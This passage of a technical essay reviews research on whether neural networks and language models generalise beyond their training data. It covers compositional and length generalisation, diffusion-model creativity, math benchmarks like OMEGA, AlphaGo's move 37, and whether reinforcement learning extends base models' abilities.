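Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. Ordinary 90 per cent margins held for 90.2 per cent of test cases from the original distribution. After the researchers changed the mix of conditions, the margins held for only 82.2 per cent, and weighting brought this back to 90.8 per cent. The researchers knew the ratio exactly because they had created the change themselves. The weighted results varied more from trial to trial because some cases counted for much more than others. Even when all the method's assumptions hold, the 90 per cent is an average over new cases, so the margins may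 fail much more often for one unusual kind of input.

### New combinations of known features

Guarantees of compositional generalisation depend on how the effects of the parts combine, since density ratios do not help with a combination that training excluded. Suppose each of the eight objects in the earlier cube example has a price. A small blue circle costs 10. Making it red adds 2, making it square adds 3, and making it large adds 5. If these effects simply add, the unseen large red square costs 10 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 20. This calculation needs only the prices of the small blue circle and the three objects that differ from it in one feature. The other three known objects should cost 15, 17 and 18, which provides a check on whether the effects add.

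Suppose the check fails because the small red square costs 19 instead of 15. Being both red and square must add an extra 4, so the known prices have revealed an interaction between two features. As long as no interaction requires all three features, the missing price is the total for the three objects with two of the features, minus the total for the three with one, plus the price of the object with none:

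(19 + 17 + 18) − (12 + 13 + 15) + 10 = 24.

But there could be a surcharge of 30 that applies only to objects that are red, square and large. The large red square would then cost 54, and nobody could detect the surcharge from the other seven prices.

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) proved a general version of this limit for kernel models, which are simplified stand-ins for neural networks. For a new combination, these models can only add up values for the features and partial combinations seen in training. If inputs have just two parts, that means adding one value for each part, so the models cannot infer from "A matches B" and "B matches C" that A matches C. They can also fail on tasks that fit the additive form, because a model may assign part of a known object's price to that exact object, and this part does not carry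 over to new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the theory also captured the behavior of several kinds of deep network on additive tasks.

Training still selects one of the functions that fit the data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, showed that several kinds of network tend to learn the function whose interactions involve as few features as possible. They proved this for three simple classes of model and observed it in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, though the tendency weakens in some settings. For the eight objects, a network with this tendency would predict a price of 24, which is correct unless there is a three-way surcharge.

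One of their examples shows the same preference causing an error. A network learns to report the majority among three voters, but in the training data the first two never both vote no. Writing yes as +1 and no as −1, the majority is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which includes a three-way interaction. The simpler function (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2 agrees with it on every training case. When the first two voters vote no and the third votes yes, the simpler function gives +1, so the network reports a majority for yes.

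If an additive structure does hold, a small amount of data can cover a very large number of combinations. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies images described by several attributes, such as a type of bird and a type of background. It assumes that each attribute contributes a separate term to the logarithm of an image's probability. A model that has seen landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water can then handle waterbirds on land, by adding the first and third groups and subtracting the second. As in the price formula, the weights add up to 1 but may be negative, which lets the method reach points outside the convex hull. The paper proves that its assumptions guarantee success on every combination that such weights can reach, and on no others.

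They also calculated how many randomly chosen combinations a training set needs. Five attributes with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations. Their formula implies that about 19,000 of these are enough for a 90 per cent chance of covering all the rest, if 100 values are enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes that the model fits the training distribution perfectly and that every attribute value occurred in training.

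The method helped on real images too. When the researchers removed one of the four bird groups from training, accuracy on the worst group averaged 43.0 per cent with standard training and 78.7 per cent with their method. With all four groups in training, their method reached 86.0 per cent.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, obtained a similar result for tasks made of T steps, where each step is one of D possible operations. In principle, training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to D is enough to generalize to all D^T tasks.

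With stronger assumptions, a model can infer interactions from data that contain no combinations. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, predict the effects of drug combinations from data on single drugs. In a simple case of their model, each drug and some random variation add to a hidden total, and the response rises with that total along a curve. Some patients who take one drug will by chance have a total as high as that of a typical patient on two, so their responses show the curve's shape at that level. This reasoning fails if the random variation is added to the response instead of to the total. The researchers report good predictions on real drug data, although their neural network does not enforce all of the theory's assumptions.

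### Inputs longer than any in training

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) probably gives the strongest recent guarantee for multi-layer transformers on out-of-distribution inputs of this kind. It compares a trained transformer with a hypothetical one that always gives the correct output, and proves that, for some length C, if the two agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

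The proof relies on fixed precision, meaning the transformer stores every number with a limited number of digits. As both models read a string, their combined internal state can then change only a limited number of times, and it never returns to an earlier state. If the models disagree on any string, they must also disagree on some string of at most C symbols.

Henry and colleagues also cover the more realistic case in which training includes only a random sample of strings. Each new symbol has at least a 1/s chance of moving the comparison to its next state, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. Strings are most informative when they are long enough for C such moves, and there is no guarantee if the training strings are shorter than C symbols. For a two-letter alphabet and C = 15, the chance of 15 moves may be as low as 1 in 32,768 in a 15-letter string, but it is at least 57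 per cent in a 30-letter string. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the guarantee by a factor of about 19,000.

The theorem's assumptions differ greatly from how developers train language models. It applies to transformers without positional encodings, which usually mark each word's position. It requires that some transformer of the kind being trained can compute the correct outputs exactly. The main result also assumes uniformly random strings and an idealized learner that in effect tries random settings until one fits all the data. The formulas for C give enormous values for models of realistic size. With 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and 16-bit numbers, C exceeds 10⁴⁷ even if an unspecified constant in the formulas is only 1. These are worst-case figures, and a particular task may need much shorter strings.

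Without fixed precision, a general guarantee of this kind is impossible. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this for transformers whose attention mechanism uses more digits as the input grows. No algorithm can take a limit on the size of such a model and calculate a training length that guarantees correct answers on all longer inputs, even for models with two layers. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which mathematicians have known since 1970 to be impossible. The result holds even if the learner sees every example up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly. Particular models may still handle longer inputs correctly on particular tasks.

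## Experiments on models whose training data are fully known

It is hard to tell whether a question is new to a commercial language model, because most developers do not publish their training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by building the training set themselves, usually from an artificial task with a few simple rules. They then know exactly whether a test item is new, and in what sense. In his experiment with binary numbers, Marcus knew that odd numbers were new to his networks because he had left them out of the training set.

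### Functions outside the training mixture

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers to predict the values of mathematical functions. Each training sequence used a different function and listed some inputs with the function's values at those inputs. To predict each value, the model had to infer the function from the earlier pairs. The main model had 9.5 million parameters and trained on about a billion sequences.

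In one experiment, half of the training sequences used linear functions of 20 variables, and the other half used linear functions in which only 2 of the 20 variables mattered. The best method depends on the kind of function, because 16 examples are too few to determine 20 coefficients but often enough to find 2. The model predicted each kind about as well as a model trained on that kind alone, which was close to the best possible. The test functions were new but came from the same distribution as the training functions.

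Another model was trained on straight lines and cosine waves. It predicted new lines and new waves well. Its predictions for a weighted average of a line and a wave were reasonable when the average was mostly one or the other, but when both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and did not fit the examples in the prompt.

These failures occurred on prompts that count as interpolation in the convex hull sense. Averaging the values of a line and a wave at the same inputs gives a prompt that is a weighted average of two prompts from the training distribution, so it lies inside the convex hull of the prompts that training could have contained. But it is out of distribution, because every training function was either a line or a wave.

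The researchers also tested waves of unusual frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one in ten million were below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled uncommon frequencies but failed on those that almost never appeared in training.

Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning from examples may depend more on what the training mixture covers than on any general ability of transformers. But their training did not reward combining functions. Every training function was either a line or a wave, so a model limited to those two types would perform just as well in training. The model did not learn to combine them without examples of combinations, but the experiment leaves open whether including some in the mixture would have taught it to form others.

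### Changing the task, the length or the format

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which is called chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasoning works outside the training distribution. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation, "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Another, "shift", moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPL gives NCCY, and shifting NCCY gives CCYN.

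The models got every answer right when the test used the same pair of operations as training. The table shows their results on a pair that did not appear in training, although both of its operations did.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
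| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation. The data therefore fitted the rules "do whatever the second instruction is" and "after a shift, always rotate" equally well. Zhao and colleagues report that the models copied the most similar sequence from training, which amounts to following the second rule. The red pixel in the cats and dogs example made the training data ambiguous in the same way.

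Even the 0.01 per cent success rate is a coincidence, because rotating and shifting give the same result for a few strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings (0.006 per cent) have this property, and the remaining successes disappeared when the researchers excluded them. The perfect final answers in the last two rows are also misleading. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so the models could perform them in the familiar order and still reach the right answer. When the researchers paired shifting with reversing the string, where the order matters, accuracy on the swapped pair was zero.

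In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi (2026) found that such equivalences have distorted this area of research more widely. Models trained only on final answers appeared to handle new combinations of operations mainly because a different combination in the training data computed the same function. Pruthi also attributes the conflicting findings in the literature to researchers having used only a few ad hoc ways to divide combinations between training and testing.

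Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by training models only on strings of four letters. The models got no answers right on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or remove letters to reach four. The number of steps had a similar effect on larger models. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, solved all two-step problems but none with one or three steps.

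To test changes in format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the prompts. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 32 per cent when noise affected 5 per cent of the prompt, and to 9 per cent when it affected 15 per cent. These figures are harder to interpret than the others because once noise has replaced or removed a letter of the string, nobody could work out the original answer from what remains.

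The paper describes chain-of-thought reasoning as a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. These experiments do not justify so strong a conclusion, because the training data never varied in the respect that the test changed. If every training string has four letters, the data contain no evidence that length can vary. The paper's theorem does not settle the matter either because, like the bounds based on density ratios, it rules nothing out when the test items could not have occurred in training.

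Small changes to the data made a large difference. Adding about 0.015 per cent of data with the missing combination was enough for the models to handle it. Packing the training text to expose the models to varying lengths improved generalization to other lengths. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a cleaner example, in which a model similar to GPT-2 had to chain two facts together. If Ann's manager is Ben and Ben's office is in Rome, for example, then Ann's manager works in Rome. Some facts appeared in training only on their own, and accuracy on chains of these facts stayed near zero. When the researchers also presented these facts in the form they take as the second link of a chain, accuracy on the unseen chains eventually rose to 100 per cent, long after the model had learned the familiar ones.

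### Rules that work far beyond the training range

Addition is a useful test of extrapolation because the same procedure works for numbers of any length. But ordinary transformers struggle to add binary numbers longer than those in training unless the digits have position labels, according to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026).

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) got a 14-million-parameter transformer to add 100-digit numbers, starting with 2 million correct examples of up to 16 digits. They wrote all numbers backward, so that 58 + 67 = 125 became 85 + 76 = 521. In this order, each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry, while in the normal order the first digit may depend on carries from all the others.

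The model could already solve some problems slightly longer than its examples, so the researchers had it answer 50,000 problems with 17 digits, added those answers to the training data without checking them, and trained it further. They repeated this with 18 digits, and so on. After 84 rounds the model was almost perfect at 100 digits. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, so it must have learned something close to the general procedure. With the same method, a model that could copy strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of more than 120.

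The model extrapolated from 16 digits to 100 relative to the correct examples the researchers supplied, but each round went only one digit beyond all the data it had trained on, including its own answers. The method requires those answers to be nearly always right, because later rounds learn from any mistakes. On multiplication and mazes, the errors accumulated until the method failed, so Lee and colleagues had to filter the answers by length and majority vote.

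A model can also learn to handle longer inputs from a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition with the digits reversed failed on numbers longer than those in training. When they also trained on longer examples of related tasks, they could add longer numbers too, often up to the length of the related examples. This is compositional generalisation, because long inputs and addition had each occurred in training, but never together.

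Lee and colleagues trained on every length from 1 to 16, whereas Zhao and colleagues used a single length. They also wrote the numbers in a form that made each step simple and increased the difficulty gradually. Comparing the two papers cannot show which of these differences contributed most to Lee and colleagues' success. The experiments on related tasks and on two-fact chains are more informative about causes, because each compares similar models with and without a particular kind of training data. In both, success depended on whether the data contained, in some other setting, what was missing from the examples of the task itself.

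Whether a model extrapolates also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating this with hundreds of random starting points. Accuracy varied between runs with the same design, so a single success or failure is weak evidence about what a type of model can learn.

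### New images from familiar patches

Researchers can use image generators to study how a network's outputs relate to specific training examples. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived formulas that predict the individual images certain networks will produce.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. During training, developers add noise to real images and teach the network to estimate the noise. For any finite training set, an exact formula gives the best possible estimate. Removing the noise estimated by this formula moves the noisy image toward a weighted average of all the training images, with more weight on those most similar to it.

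Suppose each image is a single pixel, and the training set consists of one black image (−1) and one white image (+1). Leaving aside a rescaling of the images, the weight on white is

1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²)),

where x is the current value of the pixel and σ² is the variance of the remaining noise. If x is 0.1, white gets 55 per cent of the weight when σ² is 1, 88 per cent when it is 0.1, and practically 100 per cent when it is 0.01. Each step also moves x toward white, which increases the weight on white further. The process therefore ends at exactly +1, a copy of a training image.

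The same happens with full-sized images. A network that did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training data, so any original image must come from the network doing the task imperfectly. Kamb and Ganguli traced this imperfection to two properties of convolutional networks, the type they studied. At each step, the new value of a pixel depends only on a patch of nearby pixels. The network also applies the same calculation everywhere, so the result generally doesn't depend on where in the image the patch is.

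The researchers worked out the best estimate that a network with these two limits could make. The formula is similar, but it compares each patch of the noisy image with patches from anywhere in any training image. Distant parts of the picture can then move toward different training images, forming a mosaic. In the finished image, each pixel has the same value as the center pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

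For example, suppose the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The rule then requires only that each pixel has the majority color of the patch around it. Any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfies this rule. In an image 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join, coloring the columns in pairs gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such patterns from two training images.

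The hull of the two training images contains only uniform shades of gray, so the striped images are extrapolation in the hull sense, and they are also out of distribution. Yet they are recombination, because every pixel comes from a training patch. At the edge of a stripe, the surrounding patch only approximately matches a training patch, because it contains both colors and each training patch contains only one.

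To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formulas and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They used two networks, ResNet and UNet, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the median r² over 100 images, where 1 means perfect agreement. The last column is for the formula that only reproduces training images.

| Network and training images | Patch theory | Copying theory |
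|---|---|---|
| ResNet, handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR photographs | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| UNet, handwritten digits | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| UNet, clothing | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| UNet, CIFAR photographs | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| UNet, faces | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| ResNet without image borders, digits | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| UNet with attention, CIFAR photographs | 0.77 | 0.48 |

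The theory depends partly on the trained networks, because the researchers measured how the patch size changes over time in each one and used those sizes in the formulas. The patches start large and shrink to about 3 by 3 pixels. This explains why the trained networks sometimes produced trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of mistake. Late in the process, the calculation for one leg uses only nearby pixels, so the number of other legs has no effect. The theory predicted such errors in the same images.

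The weaker fits show where the theory is incomplete. For the UNet trained on faces, the 0.90 comes from a version of the theory in which each patch can match only training patches from the same position. The version that fits the other networks reached 0.85. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places in most of these photographs, and the UNet can use the whole image to determine a patch's position.

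The last row is the most relevant to other kinds of model. Attention lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly, which violates the theory's main assumption. The network with attention often produced a recognizable object where the theory predicted only a similar but incoherent mosaic. Transformers rely on attention, so these results do not show that language models assemble their text from independent pieces.

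### Harder, combined and unconventional mathematics

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to mathematics at the level of a difficult high school competition. Programs generate the problems from 40 templates and calculate the answers, so the researchers can control how each test problem differs from the training problems. They distinguish three kinds of generalization.

*Exploratory* generalization means using a known method on a harder problem of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. *Compositional* generalization means combining two methods learned separately. For example, a model might be trained on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of a polynomial, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor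 into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.

*Transformative* generalization requires a different method from the one used in training. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. A solver can list the six possible combinations of letters and add up the arrangements of each, which gives 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n when each of three letters is available n − 1 times. The list of combinations now grows with n, but of the 3ⁿ conceivable words, only the three that repeat one letter n times can't be made, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

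Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting. The exploratory tests, which used harder problems than training did, gave good results in some areas. Accuracy on logic puzzles started at 30 per cent and rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points at the next level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 only from 6 to 10 per cent, and accuracy on level 5 was still only 3 per cent after training on levels 1 to 4.

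The model improved much less on problems that combined two skills. Training raised its accuracy on one type of geometry problem by almost 70 percentage points, from 13 per cent, but its accuracy on most combinations rose by about 6 points or less. It did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, and these mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced one skill in the pair with a related one.

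Accuracy on transformative problems remained low after training and was often zero. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model had solved only easy cases where the conventional method still worked. In another setting, on matrix rank, accuracy fell from 70 to 40 per cent, apparently because practice with the conventional method had made the model less likely to use a better one.

These results show what the model learned from the 1,000 problems, but not whether the test problems were entirely new to it. Qwen2.5's earlier training data are not public and may include some of the unconventional methods. The model scored 70 per cent on matrix rank before any practice, which suggests that it already had a way of solving those problems.

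Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the easiest problems and fell to about zero on the hardest. A lack of suitable methods does not fully explain the decline. In about 38 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on the easiest problems, it had found the right answer and then changed it. On harder matrix problems, it devoted a smaller share of its reasoning to calculation and a larger share to guesses, although its calculations were usually correct.

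Later scores are much higher. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 53.4 per cent on OMEGA for Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 9.8 per cent for an OLMo 2 model of the same size. Qwen 3 32B scored 47.7 per cent. These are overall scores, so the improvement could have come mainly from familiar problem types. The models date from 2025, and the older results are not evidence of a limit on 2026 models.

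### Whether small models predict large ones

Most of these experiments used small models and artificial data, and their results may not apply to frontier models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that strings of letters lack the richness of natural language. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to make their own work more like language by dividing the numbers into ranges and treating each range as a word, but the model hardly learned the task.

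Zhao and colleagues answer the objection about size by testing models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Larger models learned the training task faster but failed in the same way outside it. Fine-tuned language models also did badly on new pairs of operations. Llama3-8B got 8.5 per cent correct and Qwen3-14B got 0.01 per cent.

This is good evidence against the claim that the small models simply lacked capacity, but it does not rule out the effect of the other difference, the variety of the training data. Frontier models were trained on examples of the same operations in many lengths, formats and combinations, and the experiments on chains of facts and related tasks suggest that models learn general rules because of such variety. The failures after fine-tuning are consistent with this, since even a model with broad earlier training can learn a narrow habit from a narrow set of new examples.

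Positive results from small models are safer to generalize than negative ones. If a transformer with 14 million parameters can learn to add 100-digit numbers from 16-digit examples and its own answers, then transformers are not inherently confined to the range of examples people give them. A failure shows only that a particular combination of model, data and training was not enough.

But variety also makes success harder to interpret. A frontier model may solve an unusual problem because it learned a general rule or because its training data contained something very similar, and its answers look the same in both cases. Researchers can separate the two explanations only if they know what the training data contained, which is the main reason to keep studying small models.

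Olmo 3 offers a compromise. Ettinger and colleagues released all the data from every stage of its training, including up to 5.9 trillion word fragments for the base model, so researchers can search for the source of an answer in a model of useful size. Controlled experiments at this scale remain expensive because testing whether the model could manage without certain examples means removing them and training it again. The original run took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost roughly $2.75 million.

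## Whether reinforcement learning and search take models beyond their pretraining

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so even a complete record of the base model's training text, like the one released for Olmo 3, leaves out part of what the finished model learned from. Those attempts may take the model beyond its pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned to predict text.

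Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts with a test, which can correct a bias the model learned from its pretraining text. Suppose most textbooks recommend a slow method for some kind of puzzle, and a model trained on them tries a faster method only once in 1,000 attempts. If the faster method passes the test more often, training will gradually make it the model's usual choice, even though no text recommended it. But if the model never tries the faster method, training can't reinforce it. Much of the dispute is about how rare successful attempts can be before training misses them.

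### Move 37 and play without human examples

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a policy network that selects moves, a value network that predicts the winner, and a search that looks ahead. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million recorded moves, then improved by playing against versions of itself.

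AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked so odd that a commentator checked his screens for a mistake. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. That estimate came from AlphaGo's calculations, according to Fan Hui, a professional player quoted in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. He attributed the move to a style free of human tradition. But AlphaGo's model of human play still gave the move some probability, enough that 10,000 random draws from it would have a 63 per cent chance of including move 37 at least once.

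Unusual moves are also easy to find. With 36 stones on the board, 325 points were still empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked move 37 about 30 times as often as a human. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, observed that random play produces original moves, but that only effective ones count as creative. AlphaGo's achievement was recognizing that move 37 was good, using its search and what it had learned from self-play. Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, had the same estimated probability of 1 in 10,000.

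DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, only by having it play against itself, and it became stronger than the earlier versions of AlphaGo. Its knowledge of good play therefore could not be a recombination of human games.

Two properties of Go make it easier to move beyond human examples there than in a language model's work. The rules determine the winner of any game, so the result is just as reliable when the play is unlike anything humans have tried. A player who faces an equal opponent wins about half the time, so even a beginner has successes to learn from, while a language model working on a hard proof may fail at every attempt.

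### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Researchers measure how rare a language model's successes are with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 per cent for a single attempt, 63 per cent for 100 and 92 per cent for 256. A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, and which of two models scores higher can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Training raises pass@1 from 5 to 45 per cent, but with 14 attempts per problem the base model is already slightly ahead, and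 with 100 it leads by 99 per cent to 50.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

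Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, similar to those for its own most typical answers, though this comparison covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which uses the written reasoning of a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts (k), presumably because the stronger model supplied solutions that the weaker one would rarely have found.

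Luck can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they could judge six, and they found at least one valid solution for five of them. The same reversal occurred in programming, where guesses almost never pass all the tests, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

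These experiments compare a trained model with its base model, not with the training text. A base model may already solve problems unlike any in that text, and reinforcement learning could then make extrapolation more common without expanding the set of problems the model can solve. The base model's advantage at large k has limited practical value, because someone has to find the correct answer among hundreds of attempts. A user who cannot check answers benefits mainly from a higher pass@1.

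Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with reinforcement learning for much longer would eventually overtake its base model. ProRL (2025) replied that it can, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a planned sequence of problems.

### Learning to combine known skills

Another reply, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used an artificial task in which the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. They defined a skill as the ability to predict what a given function does to a string of characters. They first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function after another. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than it had practiced. It could also combine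 skills in a different task if it already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

This is compositional generalisation, since the model had already learned every part. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k comparisons show no new skills because they use tasks the base model already does well on, given enough attempts. A model that already solves nearly everything in 256 attempts has little room to improve at k = 256.

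Making familiar steps more likely can also lead to solutions that the base model would practically never produce. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 170,000 attempts. But it will solve two-step problems 9 per cent of the time, which gives reinforcement learning many successes to learn from. If practice on these raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the ten-step solution 35 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues' addition models reached 100-digit numbers in a similar way, by moving to slightly longer numbers in each round.

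*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that this process needs at least a few complete successes to begin. Its problems use two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. The table shows the pass@64 percentage on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

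| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 combined examples | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

In the third row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn, because it had occasionally succeeded on the training problems. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each, a success rate that could be as low as one in 21,000. After training, it succeeded in 48 per cent of its attempts on new problems. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on k, the number of attempts allowed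 per problem. The original model solved none of the new problems in 64 attempts, but it would probably have solved some with tens of thousands.

The second row shows how hard it is to establish which skills a model already has. These models still failed almost every time Qu asked them to perform the addition on its own, although they used it correctly within some complete solutions.

Other experiments differ on how much preparation models need. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that knew only the separate skills did not improve. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3 per cent with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised training on combinations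 brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to about 50 per cent, with half as much training data in total.

Two other papers are more favorable to reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer that was pretrained on fully known data to rewrite strings of symbols, then rewarded only for correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training and new arrangements of operations, but remained unreliable on some deeply nested arrangements.

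The choice of practice problems also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills helped much less with combined tasks. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' weak results on combined problems in OMEGA.

Most of these findings are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do, as Qu argues. If the base model already finds complete solutions, training mainly makes them more frequent. If it knows the parts and very occasionally combines them, training can produce solutions that the base model could not reach in practice. If it lacks a necessary part or never succeeds, it needs other training first. The evidence for the second case comes mostly from small models and artificial tasks.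 Real problems rarely divide into an agreed list of skills, and Qu has not yet shown that testing the skills separately predicts more than counting complete successes.

### Evolutionary search with a language model

Search can also build on a model's successes without retraining it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and revise computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity.

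One such problem is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a simple starting program and a scorer. The language model repeatedly reads some of the better programs found so far and writes new versions. The scorer runs each new version, checks that the circles fit without overlapping, and adds up the radii as its score. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a good arrangement within a time limit, so a program written in one call to the language model can test millions of arrangements.

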